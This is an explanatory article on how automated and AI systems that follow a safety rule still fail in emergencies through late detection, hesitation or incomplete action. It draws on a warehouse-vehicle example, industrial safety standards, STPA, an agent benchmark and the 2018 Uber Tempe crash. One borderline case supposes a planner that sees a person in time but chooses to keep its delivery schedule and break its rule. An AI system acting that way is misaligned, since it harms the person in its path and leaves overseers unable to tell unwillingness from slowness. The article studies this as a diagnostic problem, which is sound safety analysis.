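# How AI Systems That Obey a Safety Rule Fail in Emergencies: Late Detection, Hesitation and Incomplete Action

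## What it takes to obey a safety rule in time, and three ways to fail

A safety rule is an instruction that forbids a harm or requires a system to prevent one. "Do not hit anyone" is a safety rule for a warehouse robot, and so is "call a nurse if the patient stops breathing". Much AI safety research is about whether a system has a sound rule and will try to follow it. Such a system can still let somebody get hurt, because following a rule takes time. It can detect the danger too late, detect it in time but take too long to choose a response, or start the right response but carry out only part of it.

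The problem of acting in time is older than AI. Designers of chemical plants, aircraft brakes and car electronics have long worked with explicit time limits, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Automated vehicles made the problem more pressing, and language-model agents have recently done the same. In these agents, a language model reads the state of a website, a game or other software and issues one action after another. The model may spend ten seconds writing out its reasoning before it acts, and in most settings where people would want to use it, the situation keeps changing during that time.

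### Why a rule that requires action has a deadline

A rule that only forbids an action sets no deadline. A parked robot told to stay out of the loading bay complies by staying parked, even if it spends an hour computing.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, forbids a robot to hurt anyone "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", as quoted in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. The inaction clause means that once a person is in danger, the robot must act before a deadline, the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. The law doesn't specify the deadline, which depends on the situation, such as how fast a crate is falling or how long a patient can go without air.

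Even a prohibition has a deadline when the machine is already moving. A forklift that must not injure anyone cannot comply by changing nothing, because it would keep rolling. Whether a system must act depends on what will happen if it does nothing new.

Occasionally a person can specify the deadline in advance. Scientific American describes a Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran, that reminds patients to take their medicine. An overseer, typically a physician, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur. The robot alerts the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Alerting too soon also counts as a wrong, because it overrides the patient's own choice, so the robot must act neither too early nor too late. Most emergencies have no stated deadline and allow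 less time.

### The time budget

Between the first sign of danger and a safe outcome, a system has to do three things. It detects, meaning that it recognises that its rule applies here and now. It decides, meaning that it commits to an action; computing, comparing options and waiting for somebody's answer all belong to this step. And it acts, until the danger is past. The time budget $T$ runs from the first sign of danger to the harm that would follow if the system changed nothing. The system complies in time if

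$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le T$$

The action term, $t_{\text{act}}$, is how long before the harm the action has to begin, with the harm timed as if there were no response. This differs from how long the action lasts, because an action such as braking postpones the collision while it is under way. Detection and decision must both be finished by the deadline, $T - t_{\text{act}}$, so a faster sensor leaves more time to decide, and a prearranged response can make up for a slow sensor by shortening the decision.

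In an invented example, a warehouse vehicle moves at 2 m/s towards a person standing 4 m ahead, and its brakes slow it by at most 1 m/s². If it doesn't brake, it reaches the person in 2 s, so $T$ is 2 s. Stopping under full braking takes $v^2/2a = 2$ m, so the vehicle must start braking within the first 2 m, which it covers in 1 s. The lead is therefore 1 s, even though the vehicle takes 2 s to stop. If it takes 0.4 s to detect the person and 0.3 s to decide, the total including the lead is 1.7 s. With 0.3 s unused, the vehicle stops 0.6 m from the person.

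Now change one thing at a time:

| Run | Detection | Decision | Braking begins | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | full | stops 0.6 m short |
| Slow detection | 1.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.8 s | full | hits at about 1.8 m/s |
| Slow decision | 0.4 s | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | full | hits at about 1.5 m/s |
| Weak braking | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | half | hits at about 1.2 m/s |

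In the three bad runs the vehicle has the right rule, "tries" to follow it in any sense that applies to a vehicle, and brakes. It hits the person anyway. The bad runs do differ in how much good the braking does. Energy goes with the square of speed, so the vehicle that detects slowly still carries 80% of its original energy into the collision, and the vehicle that brakes weakly carries 35%. (The ranking is an accident of the figures chosen here. Very weak brakes would do worse than a slightly late start.)

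The same inequality applies to half-strength braking. At 0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs all 4 m to stop, so the lead grows from 1 s to 2 s, which is the entire budget. The vehicle would have had to start braking the instant the danger first appeared.

In refineries and chemical plants, engineers call this budget the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, an entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, cites the standard IEC 61508-2 in defining it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that occurs if the safety function does not perform. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, splits the response into links that match the chain above. A safety instrumented function (SIF) consists of a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve. Their combined response time must be less than the process safety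 time minus an allowance for a trip setting that is slightly off.

Dearden's main concern is that the sum grows as equipment ages. Valves stick and sensors foul, so the inequality has to hold throughout the equipment's service life. A common rule of thumb keeps the total response below 50% of the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this margin allows for compound growth of about 7% a year over ten years, which is far more than clean electrical equipment should need and perhaps about right for a valve in dirty service. The warehouse vehicle would fail this rule because it uses 85% of its budget even in good conditions. If its brakes lost a quarter of their force, it would use up its entire 0.6 m margin.

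For road vehicles, the ISO 26262 standard uses a fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The system must detect the fault, react and enter a safe state within that interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the scheme to networks of connected devices and states that the reaction must succeed, not just start, before the interval ends.

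The automotive interval and the warehouse budget start from different events. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, so its interval does not start when a person steps in front of a vehicle that is working properly. The standard also has no separate interval for deciding, presumably because the reaction to a known fault is fixed beforehand. For an AI system that has to work out its response on the spot, the interval must also include time to decide.

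The start and end of the time budget are both harder to define than the inequality suggests. Dearden starts timing when a measurement crosses the trip point, because the initiating event may be impossible to date, whereas the definition EEMUA gives starts at the failure. In the automotive industry, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* finds that engineers can record when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. Whether a system is "too slow" can therefore depend on which start and end are chosen.

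### The three failures defined

Late detection occurs when a system recognises that its rule applies only when too little time remains to comply. "Too little" means less than the system's ordinary decision time plus the lead that the action needs. For the warehouse vehicle that is anything after 0.7 s. Seeing something is not yet detection in this sense. A vehicle may register an object at once and take another second to establish that the object is a person in its path, and the rule does not bite until then. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the best-known case.)

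Hesitation occurs when a system recognises the danger in time but commits to no action before the deadline. It may switch back and forth between options, as a robot did in an experiment where it could rescue either of two other robots and sometimes reached neither. It may deliberate too long, where deliberation is the computation it does to choose an action after recognising the danger. Or it may wait for an answer from a person or another machine. The term does not imply doubt or fear, so a planner that misses the deadline because it runs a fixed 1.2 s search also hesitates.

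Incomplete action occurs when the right action starts in time but is too weak, stops too soon or leaves out a necessary part. The weak-braking run in the table is an example of the first kind. In an example of the second, the vehicle brakes fully at 0.7 s but releases the brakes one second later, when it has slowed to 1 m/s and is 1.1 m from the person. It then rolls into the person at that speed. In an example of the third, the vehicle cuts the motor on time but never applies the brakes.

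Whether a failure counts as late detection or hesitation depends on a convention. The label records which step overran the time that the design gave it. Suppose the vehicle detects the person at 0.6 s, which leaves 0.4 s before the deadline at 1.0 s. The decision normally takes 0.3 s but this time takes 0.5 s, so braking begins at 1.1 s and the failure is hesitation. Suppose instead that the vehicle detects the person at 0.8 s and decides in the usual 0.3 s. Braking again begins at 1.1 s and the impact is the same, but the failure is late detection, because detection left too little time for an ordinary decision. A faster decision would have met the deadline in the second run, and a designer who allotted only 0.1 s to deciding would call that run hesitation. For systems with no such allotment, including most language-model agents, the typical decision time has to be measured, so the line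 between the two failures is less clear.

### How older classifications sort the same events

Computer scientists who study dependability classify failures by what a user of the system observes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. In a content failure, the system delivers the wrong content. In a timing failure, the service arrives at the wrong time or has the wrong duration, and it can be early or late. When both content and timing are wrong, the service may halt, and the most extreme halt is silence, when the system delivers no service at all. Other writers often use the term "omission failure" here, but Avižienis and colleagues reserve "omission" for a class of human-made faults in which somebody doesn't perform an action they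 should have performed.

In this scheme, slow detection and slow decisions count as the same kind of failure, because both make the braking late. If the vehicle never decides on an action, the failure is silent. Incomplete action falls into three categories. Half-strength braking is a content failure, and braking that ends too soon is a timing failure because its duration is wrong. Cutting the motor without braking looks most like what Avižienis and colleagues call a partial failure, where only some of the needed functions still work.

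Dependability theory adds a chain of causes that runs through components. A fault produces an error inside the system, and the error becomes a failure once it affects the system's outward behavior. So a slow detector can be both a failing component and the cause of the vehicle's failure. The theory also distinguishes failures that the system signals from those it does not. This matters in an emergency because a vehicle that sounds its horn when it cannot stop gives the person a chance to jump out of the way.

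HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical industry. A team takes one intended function of a plant at a time and applies a standard list of guide words to it: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, and for timing early, late, before and after. Applied to "brake for the person", "late" covers the slow runs, "less" covers half strength, and "part of" covers the motor that cuts out while the brakes stay open. "More" covers braking so hard that the load slides off the forks, which is easy to miss with the other schemes. How well HAZOP sorts failures depends on how finely the team divides the function. Late detection and hesitation stay mixed if the team applies "late" to braking as a whole, so to separate them it has to apply the word to detection and to the decision in turn.

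The closest match comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: (1) the controller does not provide it; (2) the controller provides it where it does harm; (3) the controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order; or (4) the action stops too soon or lasts too long. The handbook's running example, the automatic wheel brake of a landing aircraft, resembles the warehouse vehicle. The brake command may never come, may come too many seconds after touchdown, may end before the aircraft slows to taxi speed, or may specify too little braking.

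The *STPA Handbook* calls these four types "provably complete". This seems right for the commands that leave a controller, given the sub-types for strength and direction. But it puts too little braking in the same type as braking during take-off, because in both cases the controller gives a command that does harm. The type of a failure can also depend on how the designers define the commands. If "brake" is one continuous command, letting go early counts as stopping too soon. If "start braking" and "stop braking" are separate commands, the same event counts as a stop command given too early. Incomplete action, as defined above, stays the same under either design because it depends on the effect on the danger, however the commands are divided.

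STPA also leaves the cause of a late command to its next step, in which the analyst writes scenarios. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the brake controller hesitates because processing delays hold back the command. In another family of scenarios, detection can be late because feedback reaches the controller late or not at all, leaving its model of the world out of date. A third possibility is that the controller treats an earlier brake command as having taken effect, receives no feedback to the contrary, and so does not brake again.

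The handbook's most useful contribution here may be that it turns each unsafe action into a constraint. For example, "brake on landing" becomes a requirement to start braking within a set number of seconds of touchdown, brake at or above a set level, and keep braking until the aircraft slows to taxi speed. (The handbook leaves the figures as "TBD".) A rule that names only the action leaves its timing, force and duration to be guessed, so late or incomplete action can pass for compliance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems, where written rules seldom contain such figures.

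*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer scheme for language-model agents. It sorts real-time failures by whether the model lost track of a changing situation (perception), deliberated for the wrong length of time (deliberation), or misjudged whether to act or wait (action). The researchers ran 12 models on 50 game and web tasks in which delay can spoil the result. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of the tasks when the environment was paused while the model was computing, but 14% when the environment kept running. A judging agent assigned each of 2,326 failed runs one main cause, and 41% of them were real-time failures: 19% deliberation, 13% action and 9% perception. These shares should not be applied to emergencies, because none of the tasks involved a safety rule and a single label from an automated judge is a rough measure of why a run failed.

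The scheme only partly matches the three failures. In one driving game, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort detected a gap in the road ahead at 26 s, with free pavement to the right. It waited one second and crashed at 27.3 s. Tang and colleagues count this as a failure of action. Under the definitions above it looks like hesitation, because the model recognised the danger but didn't commit to a response in time. If waiting counts as a choice, however, the model made a bad choice rather than hesitating. The scheme also has no category for an action that is too weak, which is understandable because the actions are mouse clicks, which don't vary in strength.

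All these schemes include a category for acting too early. It is deliberately left out of the three failures, because each of them ends in a harm that earlier or fuller action would have prevented. But early action can also do harm. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a crew that switches off the brake controller before automatic braking has finished. In the warehouse, a vehicle may brake hard for a shadow and be hit by the vehicle behind. This is a false alarm, meaning the system detects a danger that isn't there. A vehicle may also sound a two-second warning while the person is still out of earshot. That warning counts as incomplete action because it stopped before the person could hear it. Early action also matters because most remedies for lateness make the system act sooner and on less evidence, and they go wrong when it acts too early.

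### Borderline cases

*The vehicle never detects the person.* Strictly, this is missed detection, because late detection requires the vehicle to recognise the person eventually. But a collision ends the run, so nobody can tell whether the vehicle would have recognised the person half a second later. Repeating the test with more room, using a dummy 20 m ahead, helps distinguish the two. If the vehicle now stops, its detection was late, and a faster sensor or a lower speed would help. If it still drives through the dummy, speed was not the problem. The repeat test is much less useful for identifying hesitation, because a system stuck between two equal options may stay stuck however much time it gets.

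*The vehicle disobeys.* It detects the person at 0.4 s, and at 0.7 s its planner commits to keeping the delivery on schedule. The detection and the decision are both on time, but the decision is to break the rule, and more time would not change it. From outside, this looks exactly like hesitation, because in both cases the vehicle keeps rolling at 2 m/s with no brake lights. Only a record of what the planner committed to, and when, can distinguish the two. This is a problem for accident investigators, and a bigger one for anyone who wants to know whether an AI system is slow or unwilling.

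*The rule is wrong.* The rule tells the vehicle to brake for people in marked lanes, but the person stands just outside the marking, within reach of an overhanging load. The vehicle obeys the rule fully and on time, and the person is still harmed. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, meaning that the service matches its written description but is still unacceptable. People may discover such a fault only from its consequences. A case belongs in this category if prompt and full compliance would not have prevented the harm.

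*No action could have worked.* The person steps out from behind a rack 1.5 m ahead. Full braking needs 2 m, so the deadline for braking had passed before the person was visible. Even an instantaneous response ends in a collision at 1 m/s. The vehicle commits none of the three failures, although it should still brake, since a collision at 1 m/s is much better than one at 2 m/s. The fault lies in the earlier decision to pass a blind corner at that speed. At 1.1 m/s, the vehicle could have stopped in time even with its ordinary delays. One could also argue that the corner itself was the first sign of danger. The time budget would then start earlier, slowing down would be a feasible action, and the failure would be late detection. Who or what is at fault here therefore depends on the same disagreement about where to start the clock.

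*A late start makes full action impossible.* In the slow-detection run, the vehicle brakes at full strength for the last 0.4 m, and the collision cuts the braking short. The failure is late detection, though it might look like incomplete action to someone who looks only at the braking. A failure counts as incomplete action only if the action starts in time, and this braking started 0.8 s after the deadline. It makes sense to check the steps in order and name the failure after the first one that went wrong.

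Investigators should keep looking for other faults after labeling a failure. If that same vehicle also had half-strength brakes, it would hit the person at about 1.9 m/s, and the failure would still be labeled late detection. If the engineers then repaired only the detector, the vehicle would hit the next person at 1.2 m/s.

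## Late detection

Detection can be delayed at three stages. The first is registration, when a sensor picks up the object. Distance, darkness or an obstruction such as a parked van can lengthen this stage. The second is recognition, when the system identifies the object. The third is acceptance, when the system determines that its safety rule now applies to the object. For a vehicle, this usually means predicting a collision.

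It helps to measure registration, recognition and acceptance separately. In the slow-detection run, the warehouse vehicle took 1.5 s to detect the person but had to do so within 0.7 s. Suppose registration took 0.2 s, recognition 0.4 s, and acceptance 0.9 s because the person at first seemed to be walking out of the way. Instant registration would cut detection only to 1.3 s, and instant recognition only to 1.1 s. Instant acceptance would cut it to 0.6 s, so it is the only single repair that would have been enough.

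A system can also skip one of the steps. A vehicle may brake for an unidentified lump in its lane, and so accept that the rule applies without ever recognising the lump as a person. (Something like this happened in Tempe, but much too late.)

### Why a detector waits

Much of the delay in detection is a design choice, though slow hardware causes some of it. A shadow or a drifting plastic bag can look like a person for a tenth of a second, so a vehicle that braked after a single camera frame would often brake for no reason. Waiting for more frames prevents most of these false alarms, but the vehicle keeps moving while it waits.

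Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. A detector receives a stream of samples, such as camera frames. Until some unknown moment the samples follow a distribution $p_0$ (no danger), and from then on they follow $p_1$ (danger). The detector should raise the alarm soon after the change and rarely before it. The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running score:

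$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Each frame $x_n$ raises the score if it looks more like danger than like no danger, and lowers it otherwise. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a fixed threshold. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the mean number of samples between false alarms, and $I$ is the information per sample, meaning the average amount that one frame adds to the score once the danger is real. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p_1$ from $p_0$.)

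After the change, the score rises by $I$ per frame on average, so it reaches a threshold $h$ after about $h/I$ frames. Before the change, the score drifts down, and the chance that noise alone raises it to $h$ shrinks like $e^{-h}$. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ therefore keeps false alarms at least about $\gamma$ frames apart and gives a detection delay of about $\ln\gamma/I$ frames.

For a detector that receives 10 frames a second, the formula gives these delays:

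| Mean gap between false alarms, γ | The same gap in time | Information per frame, I | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 frames | 28 hours | 0.5 | 28 frames, 2.8 s |
| 10,000 frames | 17 minutes | 0.5 | 18 frames, 1.8 s |
| 1,000,000 frames | 28 hours | 2 | 7 frames, 0.7 s |
| 1,000,000 frames | 28 hours | 0.125 | 111 frames, 11 s |

Reducing false alarms from one every 17 minutes to one every 28 hours adds about 0.9 s to the detection delay. The increase is small for a hundredfold reduction because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$. But a car at 40 mph travels 16 m in 0.9 s, and even this reduction may be far too small. At one false alarm per 28 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars would still produce about 36 an hour.

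The information per frame, $I$, matters more. If a danger shifts a bell-curve reading by half a standard deviation, $I$ is 0.125; a shift of one gives 0.5, and a shift of two gives 2. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) states that, for market data, the delay is large for faint changes and small otherwise. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is probably a faint change for a camera, though not necessarily for a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

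Within the theory, better software can't overcome this. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives $\ln\gamma / I$ as a lower bound on the delay of any detector when $\gamma$ is large. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, credits Gary Lorden with showing in 1971 that CUSUM reaches the bound. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every fixed $\gamma$ under Lorden's worst-case measure of delay.

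In its basic form, however, the theory simplifies real driving by assuming that the detector knows both distributions and that each frame is independent of the others. Consecutive frames share the same glare and the same odd angle, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent frames, and a camera that runs ten times as fast won't cut the delay by a factor of ten. The formula also gives an average delay, so many emergencies will take longer to detect. The figures in the table are best read as a rough guide to how delay trades off against false alarms. To shorten the delay, a designer has to accept more false alarms or get more information from each frame. A designer who accepts more false alarms should also make each one less harmful.

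### The Tempe crash of 18 March 2018

On a Sunday evening in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. An experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, which hit her at about 39 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The terms in the last column are this report's, not the NTSB's.

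| Time before impact | Speed | What happened | Step or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar picks up the woman, about 350 ft ahead, and labels her a vehicle that is not in the car's path | Registration |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar reports a new object of type "other"; the system assumes it is standing still | Recognition fails |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Lidar changes the label to "vehicle", still assumed static | Recognition fails |
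| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | The label holds; the system predicts travel along the lane to the car's left | Acceptance delayed |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | The label flips several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Recognition fails, acceptance delayed |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | The label becomes "bicycle", assumed static | Nearly right label, acceptance delayed |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | The system predicts that the bicycle will ride along the lane to the left | Acceptance delayed |
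| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The label returns to "other", static and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | Acceptance partial |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The label is "bicycle" again, now fully in the car's path; steering around it no longer works; the system declares an emergency and suppresses braking | Acceptance, too late; hesitation begins |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Suppression ends; the system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Hesitation ends; action too weak |
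| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off | |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | The operator brakes | |

(The car loses some speed from about 1.5 s on, but not for the woman's sake. It was slowing for a planned right turn at the next intersection.)

The sensors registered her early, but the system took another 4.4 s to identify the emergency. Two design choices account for most of this delay. The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It also relied on typical goals for each label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but an "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the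 software didn't assume by default that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously labelled the person a pedestrian and had measured their movement.

A changing position from one sensor reading to the next is evidence that a person is walking across the road. The software discarded that evidence each time it changed the object's label. This was like resetting a CUSUM score to zero, though nothing had made the danger less likely. A CUSUM score returns to zero only when the samples themselves are evidence of safety.

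The system declared the emergency 1.2 s before impact, too late for the car to stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 s to reach full allowed strength. With those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph, so braking had to begin about 2.1 s before impact. The system declared the emergency 0.9 s after this point, although the radar had picked up the woman 3.5 s before the deadline. Late detection was therefore the first failure in the chain.

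The later failures still mattered. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking than the two limits allowed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system didn't alert her when the second began. She had been looking down towards the center console, where she kept her phone, and looked up about one second before impact.

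Action suppression fits the definition of hesitation better than late detection, because the system had already recognised a hazard and planned around it but was withholding its response. One could argue for late detection because part of the one-second delay went into checking the detection. By then, the system could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's limits, but it could still have made the collision much less severe.

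After the one-second suppression, the system checked whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake up to the maximum. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without using the full allowed braking to soften the impact. Oddly, this meant that a hazard barely within the limits got full braking, while a slightly worse one got a gentle slowdown. The suppression also began only when the allowed braking was already insufficient, so braking a second later could prevent the collision only if the hazard moved away or turned out to be less serious than it had looked.

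The gradual slowdown was far too weak, but it isn't strictly a case of incomplete action, because it also came too late and one could equally blame the specification, which the system followed. The NTSB found that a small communication delay made it unclear whether the car had even begun to slow down when the operator grabbed the wheel. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, too late to be of use to a human driver.

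The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable raised the risk of testing on public roads.

### What the suppressed second cost

An idealised calculation shows how much a one-second delay in braking can matter. It assumes a car travelling at a steady 40 mph until it brakes, a person who stays put, and brakes that immediately slow the car at 7 m/s². If the car starts braking 1.2 s before it would reach the person, it has 21.5 m left and hits the person at about 10 mph. If it starts one second later, it has 3.6 m left and hits the person at about 37 mph, with about 14 times as much energy.

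The result depends heavily on how quickly the brakes build up, however:

| Braking starts | Instant 7 m/s² | Builds up at 20 m/s³ | Builds up at 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s before | 10 mph | 18 mph | 30 mph |
| 0.2 s before | 37 mph | 39 mph | 40 mph |

The right-hand column uses the limit on abrupt braking that Uber had set at the time. With that limit still in force, removing the suppression alone would have reduced the impact speed by about 10 mph, not 27 mph. Starting from the recorded 43.2 mph raises the best-case impact speed from 10 mph to roughly 16 mph. The delay and the braking limit acted together, after more than four seconds of failed detection, so the common summary that a one-second delay killed the woman is too simple.

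However, the idealised calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. The woman was walking, so she might have been out of the way by the time a slowing car arrived. The NTSB reports that Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have handled 20 variations of her movement. The braking started 1.4 s before impact. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 also avoided the collision or slowed down a lot. Uber had switched Volvo's system off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other.

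### The case for waiting

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it worried that false alarms would cause an immature system to make extreme maneuvers. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a developmental system, but objected to the way Uber had combined it with the decision not to brake for mitigation.

The formula for quickest detection suggests that, at 10 frames a second and 0.5 units of information per frame, an extra second of evidence multiplies the mean time between false alarms by $e^5$, or about 150. These are the invented values from the table above, not measurements of Uber's system. A design team whose cars brake hard for nothing several times a day would be strongly tempted to accept a one-second delay in exchange for fewer false alarms.

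Whether a long check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If failing to brake for a real person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake as soon as the probability of a real person exceeds about 1 in 1,000. A long check then makes sense only if false emergencies outnumber real ones by more than 1,000 to 1. It is easier to justify if an attentive human can step in meanwhile, as Uber was counting on.

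The car could also have braked moderately during the check. With the same idealised brakes, slowing at 3 m/s² for that second and at 7 m/s² afterwards gives an impact at about 27 mph, compared with 37 mph if the car doesn't brake during that second. If the alarm had been false, the people inside would have felt a second of firm but ordinary braking.

Uber later removed the suppression. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its system braked even when braking could only make a crash less severe, built up braking four times as fast, and kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's claim that false alarms had not increased as a result. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Uber was then driving at no more than 25 mph and had restarted on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh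 offices.

Uber also replayed the Tempe sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and started controlled braking more than 4 s before it. If so, most of the gain came from better detection, and the question of suppression would not have arisen. But Uber ran the test itself, on a single case that it had most reason to fix.

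### Sudden stops hurt people too

Uber's worry about needless braking had some basis. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed a needless stop, and some may have involved inattentive drivers. Still, one would expect needless braking to cause crashes of this kind, because the driver behind sees no reason to stop.

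The same problem came up at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Zoox issued a voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles in March 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025).

More recent evidence covers injuries to people inside robotaxis. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury records that companies had filed with the US workplace-safety agency, and other outlets summarised them in 2026. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a contractor that employs test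 drivers for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for debris that wasn't there, and some told TechCrunch that this was still happening in July 2026.

Not all of these stops were false alarms. SlashGear describes a Waymo that was right to brake for children in its path, but the hard stop injured its test driver, who needed 175 days off work. Counting injuries therefore overstates the harm from false detection, but it does show that hard braking always carries a risk, which is the most important part of Uber's argument. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. The records cover only employees, so they don't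 show how often passengers get hurt. *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops too.

The broader record suggests that a cautious detector still does more good than harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed dozens of crashes over what was probably more than 100 million miles of driving and found that when Waymo's vehicles made mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious. In one case a Waymo stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet by Waymo's own estimate, its vehicles have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. That figure covers the whole driving system, so it can't isolate the effect of braking early. But if needless stops caused nearly as much harm as early braking prevents, such a large reduction would be hard to explain.

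### Smoke and floodwater in 2026

Two recalls from 2026 show the same delays with dangers that have less clear edges than a pedestrian. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke hiding an active fire scene that nobody had marked with traffic cones. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it backed out, and the firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

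Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software and released an update on 15 July. It described the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and found no injuries or similar events. This looks like late detection as defined here, because the vehicle responded only once it was inside the scene. In the filing, Zoox doesn't say what triggered the brakes, which might have been the smoke or something solid behind it. It also doesn't say which delay was to blame, but slow recognition is a reasonable guess. Developers have good reason to make a car ignore thin haze so that it doesn't brake for steam and exhaust fumes, and such a filter could also discard the first sign of a fire.

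A robotaxi that enters a fire scene can also obstruct firefighters. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier the top US auto safety official had told the industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Even if a vehicle avoids a collision by braking hard in the middle of the scene, it may still block a fire engine.

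In Waymo's case, the sensing worked. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (The Next Web, 2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads.

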